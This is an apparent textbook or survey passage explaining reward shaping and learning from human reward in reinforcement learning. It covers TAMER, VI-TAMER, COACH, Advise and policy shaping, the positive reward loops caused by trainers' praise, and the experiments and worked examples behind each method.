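To test how much accuracy matters, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model on the door task with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and ran each setting 20 times. Learning became clearly faster once 60% of the answers were right. When all the answers were wrong, the potential rewarded the robot for moving away from the goal. These agents started out worse than unshaped agents but still learned the task and eventually outperformed them. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected shaping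 made the robot explore more. The baseline was low, however, because many unshaped runs in the study never reached the goal.

Zhao and colleagues, who deliberately gave up the guarantee, also report gains. They gave a language model the description of each task and one successful attempt, and had it list milestones. A fixed model then judged how far along the list the agent was, and this position served as the potential. They tested three agents in two text-based environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (science experiments), with three runs each. They compared their method with GRPO, which ranks several attempts at the same task by outcome and gives every action in an attempt the same credit.

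The potentials raised the success rate in all six combinations, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points and 5.1 on average. The largest gain, from 66.4% to 74.7%, was in ScienceWorld, even though the judging model had placed only 70% of test situations at the right milestone there, compared with 87% in ALFWorld. But unlike GRPO, the method gives each action its own credit and leaves some of the potentials in the return. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, so the gain may come entirely from the finer credit, which a policy-invariant version could also provide.

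## TAMER: a separate model of the trainer's approval

Potential-based shaping protects the task reward by making the extra signal cancel out, whereas TAMER uses no task reward. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. A program learns to predict these signals, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone (2008) introduced the design in *TAMER*, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) adapted it to agents that act several times a second.

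### From a key press to an action

The program treats the trainer's signals as coming from a function H(s, a), the trainer's approval of action a in state s. It fits a model of this function, Ĥ(s, a), by regression, using the agent's past actions as examples and the trainer's signals as their labels.

First the program has to work out which action a signal refers to. A Tetris agent places less than one piece per second, so the 2008 version matches each signal to a single earlier placement. In Mountain Car, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds and people need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so the agent has moved on to a later action by the time the trainer presses the key. The 2009 version therefore divides each signal among several recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the trainer meant each one.

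For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to take any value between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses the key just as a 0.15-second step ends, that step gets no credit because it is too recent for the trainer to have reacted to it. The step before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the key press. Only the part from 0.30 to 0.20 falls inside the 0.2 to 0.6 second window, and it covers a quarter of that window, so the step gets a credit of 0.25. The two steps before that lie entirely inside the window and get 0.375 each, which brings the total to 1.

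The program then compares the signal with the model's prediction for this mixture of steps. If the model predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for the three steps, its prediction for the mixture is

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.425

If the signal is +1, the error is 0.575. With a table of predictions and a learning rate of 0.2, each of the three entries would rise by 0.2 × 0.575 times its credit, or about 0.029, 0.043 and 0.043. Knox and Stone used a weighted sum of features instead of a table, so a signal also changes the predictions for similar situations. In Tetris, the features describe how a placement changes the board, including the height of each column and the number of holes.

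If the trainer gives no feedback, the program does not update the model, because the trainer may have stopped watching or may be satisfied. The agent then takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a).

Unlike the Q-learning agents described earlier, this agent doesn't need random actions to explore. If it does something the trainer dislikes, the trainer keeps disapproving until the agent predicts less approval for that action than for another, and the agent then tries the other one. But it may never discover a good action that the trainer doesn't know about.

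### Why the agent considers only the next signal

A TAMER agent is myopic. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that a trainer's signal already reflects an action's likely consequences. For example, a chess coach who sees a pupil leave the queen undefended can object without waiting for the pupil to lose the game. In this respect, human reward is more like an action value than an ordinary reward, so the agent can choose between actions by comparing the signals directly.

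Adding up such signals would count the consequences more than once. Suppose the trainer's signals equal the true action values in the three-state environment, with the same prize of 20 and 1-in-50 chance. At the instrumental goal, the trainer gives about 18.3 for moving on to the terminal goal and 16.9 for staying. A myopic agent moves on, as it should. Given the same accurate signals, an agent that maximised their average over time would stay and collect 16.9 on every step, much as it would if the designer added each state's value to the reward.

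This view also makes learning easier. A TAMER agent only has to work out which of its last few actions the trainer was reacting to, and the rest is standard regression. An ordinary reinforcement learner has the harder task of working out which of many earlier actions deserve credit for a win.

### Where the objective comes from

Knox and Stone wrote in 2008 that behaviour is correct "if and only if the human trainer deems it correct". The trainer's intent therefore replaces the written task reward used in the other designs. Nobody has to express that intent as a formula, and the trainer can change it during training by approving of different behaviour.

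However, the agent has no direct access to this intent and maximises only Ĥ. A trainer in the self-driving car from the earlier example wants it to leave cyclists plenty of room. If she doesn't notice a cyclist, she may approve of a close pass, and the model will learn to predict approval for close passes. She may also press the wrong key or press too late, or the model may be too simple to capture the pattern in her signals. More signals can average out occasional slips, but they only reinforce a mistake she makes consistently. Knox and Stone expected an agent's performance to be limited by the information its teacher provides.

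*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) distinguishes two objectives. The task objective is what the trainer wants, and the agent doesn't know it. The learning objective is what the algorithm maximises, such as the next signal or the discounted sum of all future signals. An agent can do perfectly on its learning objective and fail completely at the task. The trainer supplies the signals, but the designer chooses the learning objective, so the designer has to find one that turns real people's signals into the behaviour they want.

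### The early lead and the lower peak

Knox and Stone told their trainers which score to aim for, but used that score only to evaluate the result. The agent received no reward from the game.

Nine people each trained an agent to play Tetris. Five had a background in artificial intelligence, and four had no background in computer science. On average, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned without a trainer.

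| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The trainers had already practised on two earlier agents, so these figures do not include all of the human effort. Even so, most of the other programs had learned nothing by the time the TAMER agents reached their peak. But after enough games, the best of the other programs cleared thousands of times as many lines as the TAMER agents.

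Some of the stronger programs used the same features, so missing information about the board can't explain the low peak. Knox and Stone suspected that the cause was their method of updating the model in small fixed steps, which had also worked badly for other Tetris programs. They also suggested that a weighted sum of these features might be able to express a good policy but not a person's approval. By the end of the fifth game, most trainers had stopped giving feedback because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

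The difference was smaller in Mountain Car. Nineteen people trained agents for 20 episodes at a time, and Knox and Stone compared these with agents that used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, to learn from the task reward. They tuned one version of Sarsa to do well over the first three episodes and another to do well over 20. The TAMER agents consistently beat the first version, but they beat the second only for the first five episodes and then did about equally well. The agents of the five best trainers stayed ahead of both versions, while those of the five worst did somewhat worse than the second.

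Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended the method to tasks where the agent sees only screen images. They replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. They trained part of the network to compress images of the game before the human trainers started, so that the network had less to learn from the trainers' signals. They also stored the signals and reused them many times.

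Nine trainers each practised for ten minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes, typically giving about 1,000 signals. After seven minutes of training, the agents' average score was higher than the trainers' average. By the end, six of the nine agents played better than their trainers. Five other people trained agents with the original version of TAMER, and those agents learned nothing useful. Two standard deep learning methods also failed, even with at least 50 million steps of practice, probably because the game's own reward is sparse. The result supports Knox and Stone's claim that a trainer needs to be able to judge good play but not to produce it.

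### What happens when the agent adds up approval

A designer might still want the agent to look ahead, because an agent that plans could learn where the goal is and find its own way there, while a myopic agent depends on the trainer to judge each kind of action. But researchers who used human reward before 2014 chose low discount factors. According to Knox and Stone, most projects used 0.7, 0.75 or 0.9, whereas designers rarely go below 0.9 with a programmed reward. One project, on controlling a prosthetic arm, used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead had a weight of 0.13. Nobody had pointed out this pattern before, and Knox and Stone had to ask some of the researchers for their discount factors because the papers didn't state them.

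Knox and Stone trace the problem with high discount factors to people praising more than they criticise. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone also looked back at 46 people who had trained Tetris and Mountain Car agents. Of these, 45 gave more praise than criticism, and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than criticism.

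Suppose such a trainer teaches the cyclist from the earlier example, giving +1 for each move forward, including the move into the goal, and 0 for each move back. A myopic cyclist goes forward from every square and reaches the goal in four moves. If the cyclist instead adds up the signals without discounting, the direct ride totals 4, but the total from riding back and forth forever grows without limit. This loop is a positive circuit, like the one a plain bonus created on the same squares.

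Discounting helps only if it is severe. In the fourth square, entering the goal is worth 1, while riding back and forth forever is worth γ/(1 − γ²). That is about 0.67 at γ = 0.5, but 1.37 at γ = 0.7 and nearly 50 at γ = 0.99, where the trainer would have to give the final move a signal of about 50 to make the cyclist finish.

A trainer could avoid the problem by giving zero for the best action and a negative signal for every other action, as potential-based shaping does on average with the ideal potential. But few people train this way. A positive signal for each good action makes no difference to a myopic agent's choices, but it encourages an agent that adds up the signals to prolong the episode.

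Knox and Stone first tested this on models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers' approval. They held each model fixed and used it as the reward for a learner with various discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car never reached the top within the 400 steps allowed. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Total predicted approval per episode generally rose as performance got worse, so the learner was succeeding at its own objective.

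These trainers had worked with a myopic agent, however, and might have given different signals to one that looked ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which people trained agents that already used the discount factor under test. They developed an algorithm called VI-TAMER for it. "VI" stands for value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state:

V(s) ← max [Ĥ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′)]

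The maximum is over the actions, and T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, which the agent has to know. The sum is therefore the average value of the next state. The agent had to find its way through a grid of 30 squares to a goal at least 19 moves away. The algorithm went through all the squares about 40 times between moves, so the agent's behaviour was always close to optimal for the current model and discount factor. Any failure at the task was therefore due to the learning objective and the signals.

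Forty-two people, recruited online, each trained one agent until it had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Knox and Stone show the success rates only in a chart, but their p-values correspond to these numbers of agents reaching the goal five times: 10 of 10 at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9, and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. The groups are small, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could easily be chance, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is much harder to explain by chance (p = 0.0006).

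The trainers tried to adapt. All trainers of myopic agents gave more praise than criticism, but most trainers of agents with a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more criticism than praise. One trainer in the 0.9 group said the agent hardly responded to the reward key and only the punishment key worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 models of approval contained at least one positive circuit. Half of the trainers who gave mostly criticism had created one, because total feedback can be negative over a session and still be positive around one circuit.

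In an earlier paper on the same data, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone suggested that if γ = 0 turned out to be ideal for human signals in general, researchers might have to stop calling the signals "reward", to avoid confusion with reward in reinforcement learning.

### Starting again at the goal

One way to remove positive circuits is to make every signal negative, so that the agent gets a higher total reward by finishing sooner. Knox and Stone reject this because it assumes that every ending is good. If every step gives a reward of −1, the goal is 19 steps away and a pit that also ends the episode is five steps away, the agent does best by heading for the pit.

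They changed what happens at the goal instead. In an episodic task, reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent gets no more praise. In their continuing version, the agent returns from the goal to the start and keeps receiving signals. The table shows how this changes the cyclist's total at γ = 0.99, starting from the first square, when the trainer gives +1 for each move forward and nothing for a move back.

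| Behaviour | Ride ends at the goal | Ride starts again at the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 3.9 | 100 |
| Back and forth for ever | 50 | 50 |

When the ride starts again, a cyclist who always moves forward earns praise on every step, while one who keeps turning back earns it on every other step. Always moving forward would still be better if the trainer gave 0.5 for moves back. More generally, adding the same amount to every signal doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task, but in an episodic task, adding a positive amount rewards the agent for staying away from the end.

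Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with the continuing version of the task and 107 trainers. Fourteen of 20 agents reached the goal five times at γ = 0.9, as did 19 of 23 at γ = 0.99 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. Below γ = 1, the discount factor made no clear difference to the success rate. A discount factor of 1 is not well suited to a task that never ends, because any policy with a positive average reward has an unlimited return. Knox and Stone describe the result at γ = 0.99 as the first successful use of human reward with an agent that looks far ahead.

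Knox and Stone also tested whether the successful agents had learned where the goal was or only which moves to make. They started the agents from ten squares off the shortest route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful agents found the goal from all ten. Agents with lower discount factors did worse, though they may also have had less experience of those squares during training. In another test, Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route near the goal. Nine of the 19 agents at γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower discount factors. Looking ahead therefore allows an agent to cope with changes that its trainer never commented on, an advantage that the myopic design lacks.

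### When the agent cannot update every state

VI-TAMER can go through every state because there are only 30. In larger tasks, agents usually make most of their updates to states near their current one. Knox and Stone tested a version that did this by simulating possible 40-step routes from the agent's current square. In the continuing task at γ = 0.99, the median number of steps before the agent first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250.

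They suspect that praise is again the cause. All values start at zero, and since most signals are positive, the squares the agent has visited end up with higher values than those it hasn't. The agent then goes back to familiar squares and updates them again. It never gets near the goal, so the trainer can't praise moves there. High starting values would make the agent explore, but it would then spend a long time ignoring its trainer, who might well give up.

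To check how far these results generalise, Knox and Stone added a pit close to the start. Falling into it also ended the episode or sent the agent back to the start. They compared episodic and continuing versions, each with full and with local updates, in groups of 14 to 16 trainers. The continuing version with full updates did best, and far more agents reached the goal ten times in that version than in the episodic one (p < 0.0001). With local updates, the two versions did not differ significantly, although Knox and Stone had predicted that the pit would widen the gap.

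In the episodic version, the agents with local updates reached the goal ten times more often than those with full updates (p = 0.0365), although two other measures showed no significant difference. If the result holds, it is probably because a weaker planner is less likely to find the positive circuits. When the objective is flawed, an agent that maximises it better may therefore serve its trainer worse.

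Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for practical use because most real tasks are too large for full updates. They leave looking ahead with local updates to future research.

### Approval that depends on what the agent already does

TAMER assumes that a trainer's opinion of an action in a given state stays roughly the same. Knox and Stone knew that trainers tend to raise their standards as the agent improves, so they used a model that gives more weight to recent signals. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that this isn't enough, because people judge an action by comparing it with what the agent usually does.

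MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a target quickly without crossing certain squares. The participants rated every step on a scale from −50, a mild electric shock, to 50, praise and treats. For the first two walks, the dog followed one of three programmed routes: across the forbidden squares, on a detour around them, or along the best route. On the third walk, every dog made the detour, and the researchers compared the ratings for its first step.

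| Route on the first two walks | Average rating of the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Across the forbidden squares | 9.8 |
| The detour | −18.3 |
| The best route | −10.8 |

The step and the square were the same in all three groups, but the average rating was positive only when the dog had behaved badly before. Although individual ratings varied widely, the first group's ratings differed significantly from those of each other group (p < 0.01). No single function H(s, a) can describe such ratings, because they differ for the same state and action.

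MacGlashan and colleagues think a better model of human feedback is the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the agent currently does in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose three actions are worth 10, 6 and 2. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about 4, and the trainer praises it. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, the middle action has an advantage of about −4, and the trainer criticises it. The best action's advantage shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it, so the trainer gives less and less feedback.

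This would explain why trainers give less feedback over time, as several studies have found. In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, feedback rose until the third game and then fell sharply, although the games stayed about the same length. But trainers may also get tired. The dog experiment is stronger evidence because the participants rated every step, and the sign of the rating changed with the dog's earlier behaviour.

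MacGlashan and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Ho, Littman and others, *Teaching with rewards and punishments: Reinforcement or communication?*, for the finding that agents which treat feedback as reward often fall into positive reward cycles. They take this as a reason to interpret a signal as a comment on the agent's behaviour, such as "that was good", instead of a quantity to accumulate. TAMER already does this, so the disagreement is over what the comment compares the action with.

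Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), adjusts the policy directly. After a signal f, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a | s)

This is the same kind of update as in REINFORCE, with the trainer's signal in place of the return minus a baseline. A positive signal makes the action more likely and a negative one less likely. If the signals equal the advantage on average, the policy moves towards higher long-term return by the trainer's standards, until no small change would improve it. The agent doesn't add up the signals, because the trainer's judgement already includes the long-term effects.

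MacGlashan and colleagues tested both methods on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, it learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three of the five but tended to forget earlier lessons. They reproduced this forgetting in a separate test by first rewarding the robot many times in quick succession for staying still in front of a ball, then training it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for doing so, it drove forward.

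Because of the many quick rewards, the program predicted an approval of, say, 5 for staying still and perhaps 3 for driving forward. A single reward of 1 was below the prediction of 5, so the program lowered that prediction, eventually below 3. In COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

The robot comparison is weak evidence about ordinary users because the only trainer was a co-author of the paper who deliberately used strategies that COACH supports and TAMER doesn't. COACH also relies on the trainer to notice what the agent currently tends to do, since the advantage depends on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) kept the same assumption about feedback in a version of COACH for neural networks, which learned from raw images in Minecraft.

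COACH's convergence guarantee also turned out to be less secure than it seemed. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally with feedback based on the policy, the reward or the advantage, even though it was designed for advantage feedback. They proposed an episodic version, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for all three. Covering all three matters because a designer can't know in advance which kind of feedback a new trainer will give.

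## Using feedback and advice to choose actions, not to change the reward

TAMER and COACH learn only from the trainer's feedback, so they don't use the task reward even if the designer has already written one. A designer who has both signals can define success by the task reward alone and use the trainer's feedback, which is richer but less reliable, only to speed up learning.

### Eight ways to combine the two signals

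In 2010, Knox and Stone took Ĥ, the model of a trainer's approval, from a finished TAMER session and used it to help a second agent that learned from the task reward. The second agent used Sarsa, which differs from Q-learning in that it corrects each estimate with the value of the action the agent actually takes next, a′, instead of the highest value available:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

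They tested eight combinations in Mountain Car, running each at least 30 times for 500 episodes. They used two of the 19 trainers' models, the best one and a typical one that ranked near the middle. For every method that needed a weight, they tried four to six values and reported the best. The table compares the total reward over 500 episodes with that of Sarsa alone.

| Where Ĥ enters | What the method does | Total reward |
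|---|---|---|
| Reward | Adds the prediction to the task reward, with a fading weight | Higher |
| Reward | Uses the highest prediction in each state as a potential | Little changed |
| Action values | Sets the starting estimates to match the predictions | Not consistently higher |
| Action values | Adds the prediction to Q wherever the agent uses Q | Higher |
| Agent's inputs | Gives the agent the prediction as an extra input | Lower |
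| Available actions | Adds an extra action, "do what the model recommends" | Higher with the best model, much lower with the typical one |
| Action choice | Adds the prediction to Q only when the agent chooses, with a fading weight | Highest |
| Action choice | Lets the model choose, with a fading probability | Second highest |

With the best trainer's model, only the two methods that act on the choice of action collected more total reward than a TAMER agent that followed the model. But all three methods in which the model's influence faded did well, and the four worst methods had no fading, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of fading from the effect of where the model is used. Knox and Stone had also tuned Sarsa's settings for the unmodified agent, which may have put the methods that change Sarsa's inputs or starting estimates at a disadvantage.

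These results come from agents with pessimistic starting estimates of about −120, roughly what a good policy earns from the worst positions. Sarsa alone did better with optimistic estimates of zero, but nearly every combination did worse with them. Knox and Stone followed the estimates step by step and found that optimism steers the agent away from the advised actions. If Ĥ makes the agent accelerate to the right, and the agent's estimate for that action falls from 0 to −10, the actions it hasn't tried are still at 0 and now look better, even though the trainer advised against them. With a starting estimate of −120, an advised action that leads to a return of −100 looks better after the agent has tried it.

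The potential-based method had the least influence of the eight. Knox and Stone suggest that a trainer's signals contain information about which action is better in a given state, but not about which state is better. For example, when the trainer gives the cyclist +1 for every move forward and 0 for every move back, the highest approval is 1 in every square. The potential is therefore the same everywhere and its changes are zero, although a myopic agent could learn the whole route from the same signals. The trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about which state is better. Harutyunyan and colleagues add that this variant used only the next signal and only potentials over states. The poor result is therefore evidence against this way of deriving a potential from approval, but weak evidence about potential-based shaping in general.

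### Acting on the choice or on the update

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, compared the four most successful methods more closely and gave them names. Each has a weight β:

- Reward shaping learns from R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) instead of R(s, a).
- Q augmentation uses Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) instead of Q(s, a), both to choose actions and to correct the estimates.
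- Action biasing uses the same sum, but only to choose actions.
- Control sharing takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability β (or always, if β is 1 or more), and otherwise lets the agent choose as usual.

The cyclist example shows why it matters whether Ĥ enters the correction rule. Suppose β is 3 and the trainer approves of forward moves as before. With reward shaping, this is the plain bonus of 3, and riding back and forth is a net gain until β falls below 2. With action biasing, a new cyclist whose estimates are all zero compares 3 for going forward with 0 for turning back, and rides straight to the goal. The 3 never enters an estimate, so it can't accumulate over a loop. Once the cyclist has learned the true values in the third square, 99 for going forward and 97 for turning back, the bias only widens the gap to 102 against 97.

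In Q augmentation, the error that drives each correction is

r + γ[Q(s′, a′) + βĤ(s′, a′)] − [Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)]

The error in Q augmentation equals the usual error plus an extra reward of γβĤ(s′, a′) − βĤ(s, a), so the method is equivalent to look-ahead advice when the states and actions fit in a table. Because the agent also adds βĤ when it chooses actions, the advice eventually cancels out, and β does not need to be reduced over time. Knox and Stone reduced β after every episode for the other three methods.

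They repeated the Mountain Car experiment with both models and added cart-pole, using a model that one of them had trained. A method succeeded fully if it beat both Sarsa alone and the TAMER agent alone, on both total reward and reward at the end of the run. Action biasing and control sharing met all four criteria in both tasks. Q augmentation also met them in cart-pole, but earned significantly less total reward than those two. Reward shaping helped in Mountain Car but made no significant difference in cart-pole, even at the best β they tried.

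A designer with a new task doesn't know the best β in advance, so Knox and Stone also looked at how each method performed at its worst β, how wide the useful range was, and whether any value worked in both tasks. The ranking was the same, with action biasing and control sharing first and no clear winner between them, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping. They concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it interferes with correcting the estimates.

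This went against common practice, since most researchers who combined human feedback with a task reward had added the two. Reward shaping, usually defended as a way to guide exploration, does so only indirectly, by changing the estimates the agent later uses to choose actions. Action biasing guides exploration directly, without changing those estimates.

The evidence for the general rule is thin, however. It comes from two small tasks, one learning algorithm and models from three trainers, one of whom was an author. The reward shaping was also unrestricted, so the comparison doesn't include shaping with a good potential function.

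### Feedback while the agent is learning

In both sets of experiments so far, the trainer had finished before the second agent began. Knox and Stone also built a version in which the trainer can step in at any time. A weight that shrinks after every episode doesn't suit this arrangement, because the trainer may start late or comment on only one part of the task. They therefore made β depend on how recently the trainer had been active in similar situations.

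The agent divides its situations into overlapping regions. Each region has a trace between 0 and 1 that rises while the trainer is training there and shrinks on every step without training. If f is the list of how strongly the current situation belongs to each region and e is the list of traces, then

β = c(e · f) / (the sum of f)

where c is a constant. Suppose the situation belongs to two regions with strengths of 0.8 and 0.2, whose traces are 1 and 0.5. The weighted average is 0.9, so with c = 100, the value Knox and Stone used for action biasing in Mountain Car, β is 90. In an area where the traces average 0.05, β is only 5. When the trainer leaves, β shrinks towards zero everywhere.

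One of the authors trained all the agents. Each session took about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in cart-pole, so there were only three runs per condition. Action biasing and control sharing beat Sarsa in every condition, although there were too few runs for statistical significance. Early training helped most. But in three of four comparisons, agents that had already learned alone for 20 or 25 episodes did better once training started than new agents with a trainer, and in the fourth they did about equally well. The trainer had evidently built on what they had learned instead of erasing it.

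### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Action biasing and control sharing still turn a comment such as "that's right" into a number, whose size someone has to choose. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues proposed treating the comment instead as evidence about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, needs an estimate of one quantity, C, the probability that a "right" or "wrong" label is correct.

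For each action, the agent counts the "right" labels and subtracts the "wrong" ones. Call the difference Δ. If an action may be good or bad independently of the others, and both are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is good:

Cᐞ / (Cᐞ + (1 − C)ᐞ), where the exponent ᐞ stands for Δ

At C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, and two give 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. At C = 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5 however many labels there are. If exactly one action is best in each state, an action's score is C raised to its own Δ, times (1 − C) raised to the sum of the other actions' Δs.

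The agent also learns from the task reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action and so gives the probability that each action is best. Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales the products so they add up to 1.

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and from its own experience it assigns left a probability of 0.3 and right 0.7. The trainer has approved of left twice and never commented on right. With C = 0.8, the labels give left a score of 0.8² = 0.64 and right a score of 0.2² = 0.04. The products are 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.192 and 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028, so the agent goes left with a probability of 0.192 / 0.220, or about 0.87.

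If the agent later becomes 99% sure from its own experience that right is better, the products are 0.0064 and 0.0396, and it goes right with probability of about 0.86. Better evidence has outweighed the trainer's advice, so nobody has to fade the advice out. Ten mistaken approvals of left would be much harder to outweigh, because at C = 0.8 they favour left by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The formula treats every label as an independent observation, but a trainer who has misjudged an action once is likely to misjudge it again.

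Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher and 500 runs of 300 episodes. The table shows the Pac-Man results on a scale where 0 is the total reward without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible.

| Method | Every action labelled, always correctly | 10% labelled, always correctly | 50% labelled, 80% correctly | Every action labelled, 55% correctly |
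|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.47 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −2.87 |

When the labels were barely better than chance, Advise gave them little weight, while the other methods hurt performance. The comparison favours Advise because it received the true value of C, while Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings throughout. They argue that knowing C wouldn't have told a designer how to set the other methods' parameters. Advise lost most of its advantage when it used an estimate of 0.55 and the true value was 0.8. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare.

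The results support only half of Knox and Stone's rule. Action biasing scored higher than reward shaping in all eight conditions across the two games, often by a small margin, but control sharing scored lower than reward shaping in all eight. Under control sharing, each decision is made entirely by either the trainer's side or the agent, so the method can't weigh one against the other, and it performs badly when the feedback is poor. Reward shaping led to the familiar problem of loops. In Frogger, feedback rewards larger than 1 could trap the agent in endless circles, and in Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near and drove it away.

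Griffith and colleagues' method assumes a single best action, so they subtracted 10 from the task reward for any other equally good action. A designer would not want to do this in a real task, and it leaves open how well the method works with people who accept several good strategies.

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 26 people and dropped the assumption of a single best action. The participants watched videos of Pac-Man games and labelled the moves. A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games, multiplying its own action probabilities by those from the labels, with C set to 0.7. A simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy labelled the same moves.

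| Source of the labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The people's labels were more useful than the simulated teacher's, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The simulated teacher marked any move that differed from its own strategy as wrong, even if the move led to a win by another route, whereas a person might approve of both routes. Q-learning always solves these boards, so all the agents eventually learned to win, and the scores measure how quickly they did.

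The participants gave no label about 30% of the time, and the agent learned faster if it treated silence as approval, even when the researchers had told people that Pac-Man would take silence as a sign it could have done better. But the moves in the videos were much better than random ones, and labelling every move good worked better than labelling every move bad. Treating silence as approval may simply have led the agent to choose moves that were good anyway.

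### Turning any advice into a potential

Advice can also come from a program that gives a number for every step, such as 1 for every move to the right or down. When this kind of advice was added to the reward, the agent got stuck in a loop on the 20 × 20 grid. Potentials would prevent the loop, but advice about actions is hard to express as potentials. Suppose an expert gives an action a potential of 1 in two states, the first of which leads to the second. Without discounting, the shaping reward for taking the action in the first state and again in the second is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no extra reward for following the advice.

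Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted a potential whose changes reproduce the expert's advice, and they let the agent learn it. Write A(s, a) for the advice. The agent learns a second set of action values, Φ, from the negative of the advice, while it learns Q from the task reward plus a shaping reward. When Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The left side has the form of look-ahead advice and, on average, equals what the expert asked for. Since Φ changes during training, the shaping reward uses its successive versions, γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a).

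On the grid, the agent using this method learned much faster than one without advice. In cart-pole, where a run could last at most 10,000 steps, agents with the learned potential balanced the pole for about 9,980 steps at the end of training, compared with 9,510 for agents with the plain bonus and 5,110 for agents without advice. These figures are for each method's best discount factor.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that the method leaves the best policy unchanged. By their calculation, the shaped action values differ from the original ones by Φ₀, the potential at the start of training. If Φ starts at zero, the agent can take the action with the highest shaped value without correcting for Φ₀.

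Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the mistake in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. From step t onwards, all the potentials cancel except Φₜ(s, a), the potential at that step. Φ₀ is right only for the first state and action the agent ever encounters.

Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 8 under the task reward, and the expert gives 5 for the second one and nothing afterwards. Φ starts at 0 and settles at −5 for the second action, so the shaped values become 10 and 13, and the agent chooses the wrong action. Harutyunyan and colleagues' own result also supports this. If the shaping reward equals the advice on average, an agent with a settled Φ learns from the task reward plus the advice, so the advice again acts as a plain bonus.

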